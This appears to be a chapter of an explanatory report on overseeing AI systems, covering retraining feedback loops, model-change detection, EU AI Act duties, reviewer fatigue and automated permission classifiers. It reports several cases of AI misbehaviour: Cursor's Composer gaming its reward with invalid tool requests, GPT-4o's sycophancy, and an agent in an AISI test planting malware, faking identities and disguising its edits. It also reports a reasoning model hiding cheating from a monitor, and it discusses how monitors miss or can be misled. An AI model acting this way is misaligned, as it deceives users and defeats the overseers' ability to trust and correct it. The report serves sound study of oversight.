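### Testing for feedback before launch

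An organisation may not know whether its predictions affect outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose testing this before the model goes into use by randomly assigning each case a prediction of 0 or 1, waiting for the outcomes, and comparing the two groups with a standard statistical test. Random assignment makes the groups alike in other respects, so a clear difference in outcomes must come from the predictions. Comparing the groups that a real model creates wouldn't work, because a good model sorts cases into groups whose outcomes would differ even if the predictions had no effect.

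If $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ are the shares of cases with a given outcome in the two groups, and $m$ is the average of the two shares, the number of cases each group needs is about

$$N = 3.84 \times \frac{2m(1 - m)}{(\alpha_1 - \alpha_0)^2}.$$

The office could test the model's effect by withholding its recommendation from caseworkers on a random share of claims, but nobody should refuse benefits at random. If caseworkers refused 30% of claims without the recommendation and 40% with it, the formula gives about 175 claims per group. If the rates were 30% and 32%, it gives about 4,100. At these sizes the expected difference only just reaches statistical significance, so the test would miss it about half the time, and the office should roughly double the numbers.

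Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the method on real data from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the "prediction" and a click as the outcome, and found an effect in the men's section but not in the women's. The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. An item's position on a page is only a rough substitute for a prediction about a person, so the result shows that the test can detect a weak effect in real data, but not how strong such effects are in lending or welfare. The method also assumes that the effect is similar for everyone. If the model's advice made caseworkers stricter with some claimants and more lenient with others, the average could hide both effects.

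### Models that learn from their users

Some companies now update models far more often than monthly. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on the reactions of the people who use it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle, in which "RL" stands for reinforcement learning:

1. Collect billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
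2. Turn users' reactions into rewards, for example by checking whether they kept the model's edits.
3. Adjust the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. Run the new version through a set of tests to look for serious declines, and release it if it passes.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison with real users, the updated model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. For an earlier system, which suggests code as the user types, Cursor reported that releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. It also reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

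Cursor could release more than 560 versions of Composer in the 118 days the benefits office would need to notice its rise in errors. It can do this with some safety because it has a huge number of interactions and users usually react within an hour. Most programmers also notice quickly when code doesn't work, whereas a claimant may never find out that a refusal was wrong.

Frequent feedback still caused trouble. Cursor's software at first discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool. Failing a task lowered the reward, but an invalid request didn't affect it, so Composer learned to send invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. This is another case of the missing-outcome problem, except that here the model learned to cause the missing outcomes. Cursor fixed it by counting invalid requests as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead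 of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Through monitoring, Jackson and colleagues noticed that the model was editing less, and they changed the reward.

OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

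The update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the positive results. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

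The users' ratings couldn't expose the problem because they were part of the cause. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a more flattering model scores better both in training and in any trial that relies on those ratings. The benefits office could repeat this mistake by treating caseworkers' agreement as a measure of quality. A model trained on their corrections may learn to recommend whatever they tend to accept, and the rate of agreement would rise even if all the caseworkers were applying the rule on resignations wrongly. Having independent reviewers decide a random sample of cases afresh avoids this problem.

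OpenAI did not announce this update in advance because it expected the change to be minor. It has since said that it will announce even subtle updates, and will block a release over behaviour problems even when its metrics are good.

### Detecting unannounced changes

Most organisations use a language model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the supplier's servers. They can't inspect the weights, so the supplier could change the model without telling them. Logging the version name doesn't help if the same name now refers to a different model.

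*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect changes in a model accessed through an API. The researchers send the letter "x" and ask for a one-token reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so they average them over many requests and test whether the averages have changed more than chance would explain. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, though it had trouble detecting a lighter form of fine-tuning that alters the model much less. Hourly checks for a year would cost about $0.14 at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146 or more for the alternatives the researchers tested.

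Researchers monitored 189 model connections from ten providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them in OpenAI's 19 connections. All but three of the suspected changes affected models with downloadable weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two wouldn't share details, so most of the 37 remain unconfirmed.

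Only 23% of the reachable connections on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities. A later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the reply itself. It looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first. With deliberate randomness switched off, most prompts produce the same first token every time, but on these the model alternates between the two, partly because of the rounding differences that can make identical requests diverge. Even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two tokens disappears from the replies.

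An unchanged model that is equally likely to give either of two tokens would still give the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore combine five such prompts, with three replies to each, and look for a difference that lasts at least four days. In 23 days they found eight lasting changes across 53 connections. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter model to an entirely different 14-billion-parameter model.

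A dishonest supplier might hide a model change by recognising test prompts and sending them to the old model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test whose queries are hard to tell from ordinary use, but it requires a trusted copy of the original model for comparison.

None of these methods measures whether decisions have got worse. New hardware could trigger an alarm without affecting any claims. The benefits office could therefore also run 200 old claims with agreed answers through the whole system every night. If the recommendations on those claims change, the model, the instructions or the guidance index has probably changed. If they stay the same while refusals of new claims rise, the cause is more likely a change in the claims or the caseworkers. Someone has to revise the agreed answers whenever the law changes,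 or the test will count outdated decisions as correct.

### Rules for systems that change

Regulators have usually approved a product as it stands on one day, which works poorly for a model that changes every month. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes they intend to make, how they will develop and test them, and what risks the changes carry. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new review.

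Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. A high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" must go through a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider planned at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial. The benefits office's supplier could plan to fine-tune the model each month on caseworkers' corrections and release each new version only if it passes specified tests.

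The main difference is that the FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, while for most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that assess benefit claims, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. A provider could write a plan with weak tests, and a regulator might not read it until something went wrong.

The AI Act is more explicit about feedback loops. Article 15(4) requires developers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. It doesn't specify a method, but training only on cases where caseworkers overruled the system would be hard to defend if the developer never examined the cases where they accepted its output.

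Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. The benefits office's supplier can't do that alone, because the office holds the records of appeals and the results of any second review. Unless their contract requires the office to share them, the supplier may see little more than how often caseworkers clicked "accept".

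## Can people oversee decisions as they happen?

A caseworker deciding whether to accept an AI system's recommendation is the only person who can stop a wrong refusal before it takes effect. For this reason, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind. It also warns that simply adding a person is unlikely to prevent harmful decisions.

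### What a reviewer needs

In 2025 a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers examined when oversight is effective. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports four conditions: the overseer needs the power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. For a caseworker, this means having evidence, time, competence, authority and a way to change the outcome.

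The evidence should include at least the claim form and the guidance passages, because the model's one-line reason may not reflect how it reached its answer. In the March case even these wouldn't have been enough, because the search had missed the page that exempts carers, so the caseworker would have had to know about the exemption already.

Competence also includes knowing how the system behaves. The EDPS gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Pilots had too little information and training on the software and hesitated or struggled to override it. This contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019.

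An organisation can appoint advisers without giving them the authority to change its decisions. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS the group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Reviewers who do have formal authority may be afraid to use it. A caseworker can share the blame for a mistake made by following the model, but will look bad if they overrule it and it turns out to be right.

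Finally, the person overseeing the decision must be able to change it before it takes effect. If the software sends a refusal letter as soon as the model produces its output, even the most careful caseworker can only start a correction afterwards.

### How many reviewers would it take?

Suppose a group of AI agents takes 500 actions an hour, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to judge each one. Reviewing an hour's actions then takes 500 × 30 = 15,000 seconds. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so keeping up requires 15,000 / 3,600 ≈ 4.2 reviewers working without a break. If each reviewer works 45 minutes of every hour, keeping up requires six.

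Four tireless reviewers could handle 480 actions an hour, so the queue would grow by 20 every hour. After an eight-hour shift, 160 actions would be waiting, and each new one would wait 20 minutes for a decision. The agents could pause for approval and lose much of the speed that people wanted from them, or they could carry on, but then the review would no longer happen in real time. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) includes "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it examines.

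Thirty seconds may be plenty of time to review a command that lists files, but it's very little for one that only makes sense as part of a long plan. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a reviewer has to keep track of the agent's goal, earlier actions and choice of tools, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it.

The benefits office handles fewer cases but needs longer for each. If it receives 100,000 claims a year and a proper review takes 20 minutes, reviewing them all takes about 33,000 hours, or roughly 20 full-time caseworkers. Four-minute reviews would need only about four caseworkers, so a manager who bought the system to save money will be tempted to plan for those instead.

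### The study of 1,053 testers

Even a reviewer who has enough time may not use it well. Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic that can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. In August 2026 the company announced that an automated check would replace most of these requests by default for many customers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the check with human reviewers:

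1. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the purpose. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what.
2. The testers approved or rejected Claude's requests as they worked.
3. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.
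4. The research company recorded whether the tester approved the command. Anthropic compared the results with those of the automated check on the same commands.

The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The automated classifier, which checks for destructive or irreversible actions among other things, blocked 937 (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same however long the session lasted.

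The fall from 17% to 5% looks like declining vigilance, the tendency to notice less as a monotonous task goes on. But testers who approve everything quickly probably reach their fiftieth request sooner, so part of the fall could come from the later results including more of them. Anthropic doesn't say whether it allowed for this. Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, since fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands.

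Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to justify a change to the product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file was deleted, and people may well be more careful with their own work. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual.

The comparison also leaves out how often the classifier blocks safe commands. A classifier that blocked every command would have stopped all 1,053 dangerous ones, but also every safe one. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer include a blocked action, but it doesn't report how many of those blocks were mistakes. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that people miss dangerous commands than that the classifier is a good replacement for human reviewers.

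Adding a human reviewer to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The classifier allowed 116 dangerous commands, and testers blocked six of them, or about 5%. They blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier caught and approved the other 800. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, because testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's.

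### Approval as a habit

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This isn't necessarily careless, since most requests are probably safe. Many users have also set Claude to ask them less often. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a request, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

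Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. They add that the person approving usually has another job to do at the same time. For example, a programmer wants to finish the program, and each request interrupts the work.

The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them for a whole task, compared with 3% of its permission requests. A plan arrives before the work starts, when the user is probably still thinking about what they want, and it describes the task in terms they can judge. This suggests that people pay more attention to a few meaningful decisions than to many small ones.

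Users may reject a plan because they prefer another design, and Anthropic didn't test whether they notice a dangerous step in one, so we can't conclude that plan review is 13 times as safe. An agent can also depart from a plan after the user approves it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

### Deferring to the machine

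Even a well-rested expert who studies a case carefully can make mistakes, because seeing the machine's answer changes how people judge the evidence. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The system suggested a category on the standard mammogram reporting scale, and the radiologists were significantly less accurate when its suggestion was wrong. This affected both experienced and inexperienced radiologists. The study was small, but it tested trained people doing their own job, so it complements the test with hired coders.

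Because of automation bias, a system meant only to advise people can in effect make the decisions. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool called HART that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the rating. This could also mean that the ratings were often right, so the example is weaker evidence than the experiment. The EDPS still recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations treat the system as if it were making the decisions.

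The benefits office's caseworkers see the model's "refuse" before they open the claim form. They may then search the form for the resignation the model mentioned and overlook the sentence about a sick relative.

### Bainbridge's irony

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", which Mitchell and colleagues apply to AI agents. The more an automated system can do, the less its operators practise the task and follow what is going on. They are then least prepared when the system fails and they have to take over.

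In the benefits office, the process might take a few years. The model handles ordinary claims well, so caseworkers stop deciding them from scratch. They gradually forget the less common exemptions, and new colleagues never learn them. Only the unusual claims still need a person, and those require the forgotten knowledge. Better models could make this worse, because caseworkers would have even less reason to practise and would see errors less often.

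The evidence on AI agents so far is mostly early studies and self-reports. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers who became "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and struggled to find even simple faults. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions and asks the person to authorise them, which requires following a plan as it unfolds. That difference is real, but it doesn't show how much skill people lose or how quickly. An office could measure this by having its caseworkers decide some claims without the model each year and checking whether their accuracy changes.

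Tired reviewers can also affect the model. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers treat approval as a sign of quality, training may favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next review even less careful.

### When more review makes things worse

If reviewers' attention is limited, sending them every action may be less safe than sending only some. Turan (2026) explored this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with a simulation that used 125 possible actions by a coding agent. Turan had labelled 42 of them by hand as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions that should be blocked. A language model and some fixed rules gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest went ahead.

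The reviewer recognises every dangerous action at first but becomes less reliable after a certain number of reviews. If $\ell$ is the number of reviews so far and $C$ is the reviewer's capacity, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\, \ell - C)\big).$$

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. Suppose the eightieth action is dangerous. If the system sends every action to the reviewer, the reviewer has a 20% chance of catching it. If the system sends only 40% of actions, including this one, the reviewer sees it about 32nd and has an 86% chance of catching it. However, any dangerous action among the other 60% goes ahead without review.

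Turan varied the share of actions sent to the reviewer to find where the fewest dangerous ones got through:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In a simulation with a capacity of 25, a cautious system that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the malicious action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. When a system sent only 26% of routine actions, the attack never succeeded until there were about 100 harmless actions, but the protection then wore off.

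These results all follow from an assumed fatigue curve, which Turan acknowledges was not fitted to human data. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect and never recovers from fatigue, while Anthropic's testers started at about 17%. If real reviewers are that unreliable when fresh, sending them fewer cases can't help much unless their reviews also improve. The 64% figure isn't a suitable target either, because two-thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous, while nearly all of a real agent's actions are routine. The simulation does show that having a person check everything is not necessarily the safest policy, and that the answer depends on how quickly reviewers tire.

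Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan had a language model label the actions in the role of three different reviewers. Their agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones, but an organisation that wants consistent reviews would be wise to write down which actions reviewers should stop.

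### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives in full, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

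- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Even with a second check, poor reviewers can still miss most errors. Two people who each caught 13.6% of errors would together catch about 25%, and only if their mistakes were unrelated.

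The organisation that uses the system must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Together, the two provisions cover most of what a reviewer needs. Neither mentions time, although "necessary support" could arguably include it.

The duty on automation bias is weak. Providers must enable people to remain aware of the bias, but the radiologists' results give little reason to think awareness would be enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal paper, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address two causes of the bias, the system's design and the setting in which people use it. The paper also says the awareness duty will probably be hard to enforce. For example, the benefits office's supplier could add a warning about automation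 bias to the screen, but caseworkers would still have only the four minutes per claim that the office gives them.

Ben Green, a scholar of public policy and technology, argues that people are generally unable to perform the oversight that such rules expect of them. He says the rules can then do harm, because the presence of a reviewer makes a faulty system seem acceptable and shifts the blame to the reviewer. He wants public bodies to show that a system suits the decision, and that there is evidence the planned oversight works, before they adopt it. Mitchell and colleagues, who cite Green, likewise complain that official frameworks list what overseers must be able to do, with little discussion of whether they realistically can.

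Article 14 says that people must be able to oversee the system "effectively", so a regulator could interpret it as requiring the evidence Green demands. Nobody knows whether regulators will, because the requirement doesn't apply yet.

### Designing a review that people can do

Mitchell and colleagues want to keep human oversight, but they want developers and employers to design it around the limits of human attention. They collect measures from earlier research on automation and human behaviour, several of which would suit the benefits office.

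Caseworkers could record their own decision before they see the model's. This keeps the recommendation from influencing how they read the form, and the log shows any disagreement. But it also loses much of the time the model would save, so the office might do this only for claims the model recommends refusing.

The office could also ask people to make fewer decisions. Software can check what needs no judgement, such as whether a form is complete, and people can review related actions together. The EDPS suggests that a welfare system should detect unclear cases, such as when records contradict the declared income, and hand them to a person. That would help with many claims, but a system may fail to detect an unusual case like the March claim.

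Employers can also change working conditions by enforcing breaks, moving people between tasks, and having caseworkers decide some claims unaided to keep up their skills. They can drop targets that reward speed, such as bonuses based on claims per day, because these give caseworkers a reason not to read the claims.

An office can test whether any of this works by planting known errors and counting how many its reviewers catch, much as Anthropic did. Mitchell and colleagues call them "canaries". The office would have to make sure that no planted refusal reached a claimant. It would also need a fair number of planted errors, because a caseworker who catches three out of 20 has a measured rate of 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. Comparing two designs of the screen is more practical than measuring each caseworker, because the office can pool its caseworkers' results.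 About 120 planted errors for each design would give it an 80% chance of telling a catch rate of 30% from one of 15%.

The office could also track how long reviews take. If the typical review falls from four minutes to 40 seconds and the rate of agreement doesn't change, caseworkers have probably stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the data to judge staff. Caseworkers who know about the timer could also leave the claim open while they do something else.

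Mitchell and colleagues present no trials of these measures on AI agents, and they cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that make them rely on AI less. Langer and colleagues propose that organisations compare different designs, measure how often overseers detect and override wrong outputs, and keep revising their arrangements based on the results. The case for better-designed oversight is therefore reasonable, but the size of the improvement is unknown.

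### A harmful change that people stopped

Human review did work in an incident in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge, and had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but the maintainer refused the change.

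Reuters (2026) found the person who had raised the alarm, Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas. Demir had been looking for projects to contribute to after more than 20 internship rejections. He noticed that a proposed update to a network scanning program contained hidden malware, and he posted a warning. The agent used the account that had proposed the update to reply that the update was harmless. It then used a second account, supposedly belonging to a German engineer called Lena Brandt, to agree.

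Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot, which confirmed his suspicion, and he maintained his accusation. The program's creator then rejected the update "for security reasons".

Demir's situation was very different from that of someone clicking through permission requests. He was examining one change with no deadline, knew how to read the code, and could ask for a second opinion. The maintainer had the authority to reject the malicious code, which couldn't enter the project without approval. The agent put pressure on both people's judgement, which a caseworker's software normally doesn't do, but it couldn't take away their time or evidence.

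One success does not show how often maintainers catch such changes, since the ones they miss may stay hidden. AISI describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several of the cases, because it depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

AISI's own oversight was slower. Nobody was watching the agents as they worked. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, but the institute's security team noticed them only on 28 July, when general monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute has tightened the agents' internet access and now monitors evaluations in real time.

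## What can automated checks do in real time, and what is left to people?

In Anthropic's study, an automated check called auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. It checks commands before they run, so it works in real time even when an agent acts faster than anyone can read. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every Claude Code plan.

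### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sets out the route that an action takes:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review and undo them later.
2. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, which is a separate language model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results that its tools returned.
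3. The classifier first gives a one-word verdict, under an instruction to block if in doubt.
4. If that verdict is to block, the classifier looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and hands over to the user. If there is no user present, it ends the session.

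The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block, such as deleting data irreversibly, sending it outside the organisation, turning off logs or skipping a required review. It also has to judge what the user authorised. A request to "clean up my branches", for example, doesn't authorise a mass deletion. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, which includes sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

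Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't influence it to make a bad decision. It also withholds tool results because a web page or file may contain hidden instructions. A separate detector scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

### How often it is wrong

Anthropic published these error rates for the original version:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
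|---|---|---|
| Safe actions blocked, among 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its authority | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used those cases to tune the first stage, which may make the result look better than it is. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

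Anthropic later hired the safety company Apollo Research to insert artificial attacks into real coding sessions, then strengthened the classifier against them. Across the attacks Anthropic had seen and a set it hadn't, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. These attacks were deliberately malicious, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work.

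Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. The comparison also depends on how many sessions the systems flagged in each mode, which Anthropic doesn't report. Auto mode would look slightly worse if, for example, they flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, because such harm would then appear in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions.

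Outside tests have produced much higher error rates. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents tasks such as deleting old files or cancelling jobs. Claude Code's check approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond what the task allowed (54%) and blocked 37% of the permitted ones. OpenAI's Codex approved 93% of such out-of-scope actions, and Alibaba's Qwen Code approved 80%. The requests were deliberately ambiguous, which makes the test harder than most real work. The samples were also small, and the number of actions wrongly approved out of the same 24 varied between runs (10, 13 and 16).

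Some actions never reach the classifier. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites an earlier external test of auto mode in which 36.8% of actions fell outside the classifier's scope.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an organisation's agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A check that detects 89% of harmful actions catches 89 and misses 11. If it also blocks 0.5% of the safe actions, it raises 0.005 × 999,900 ≈ 5,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is then

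$$\frac{89}{89 + 5{,}000} \approx 1.7\%.$$

Perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 2%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.05% would raise it to 15%. The share depends just as much on how common harmful actions are. If 10,000 of the million actions were harmful, 64% of the alarms would be real.

A person who received all these alarms would see about 56 false ones for each real one. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 424 hours. After dozens of false alarms in a row, a reviewer would reasonably expect the next one to be false too, and could easily approve the action without reading it. If reviewers rejected only 13.6% of the harmful actions, as the testers did, they would stop 12 of the 89 and let 77 through. They might do better than the testers because they would know that a check had raised an alarm, but letting them overrule the automatic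 blocks could still make the system less safe.

Auto mode largely avoids this problem by sending a block back to the agent instead of the user. A false alarm then usually means the agent has to make one more attempt. OpenAI's equivalent for Codex works similarly. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on internal use: of 10,000 actions, 720 needed approval. The check denied seven, the agent found another way for four of those, and only three reached the user. That user has time to consider each one, but never sees the 713 approved actions, which would include any that the check wrongly approved.

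A false alarm can do more harm outside programming. If the benefits office's software wrongly blocked a payment, the claimant would have to wait until a person cleared it.

### Checking actions, reasoning or activations

A check can examine a model's actions, its written reasoning, or its activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it runs). A check on activations is usually a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise patterns in those numbers.

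| What the check examines | Cost | Delay | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | A call to a second model for each action | The action waits for the verdict | Harm that depends on files or instructions the check didn't receive |
| Written reasoning | More, because the second model has more to read | Longer, if the action waits | Influences the model didn't write down |
| Activations | Very little, because the model computes them anyway | Almost none, and an alarm can come mid-sentence | Cases unlike those in the probe's training data |

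Checks on actions can be quick and cheap. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) reports a typical delay of 120 milliseconds and a cost of $0.46 per thousand requests for one model. Beno works for Agent Approve, whose name suggests a commercial interest in such checks.

Written reasoning can reveal a plan that the actions alone don't. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a monitor caught far more cheating on programming tasks when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions, because the model often wrote out its plan. When the researchers penalised such statements in training, the model cheated less but no longer mentioned the remaining cheating in its reasoning, and the monitor missed almost all of it. Reasoning can also mislead a monitor, as it did when Anthropic's monitor flagged far fewer of Mythos 5's actions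 with the reasoning than without it. A monitor may therefore do worse when it reads reasoning that is convincing but wrong.

This kind of check may be getting weaker. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that the model can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind has also called its Gemini 4 Argon more challenging to monitor than past models, though the company says the reasoning is still legible and informative. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish how much reading the reasoning helps a monitor, so that outsiders can follow the trend.

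Probes don't depend on what the model writes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best were about as accurate as a Gemini model asked to judge each request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Errors fell further, though by an uncertain margin, when a language model judged the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain. But probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones until the researchers redesigned them, and the new designs did little to stop attackers who adapted to them.

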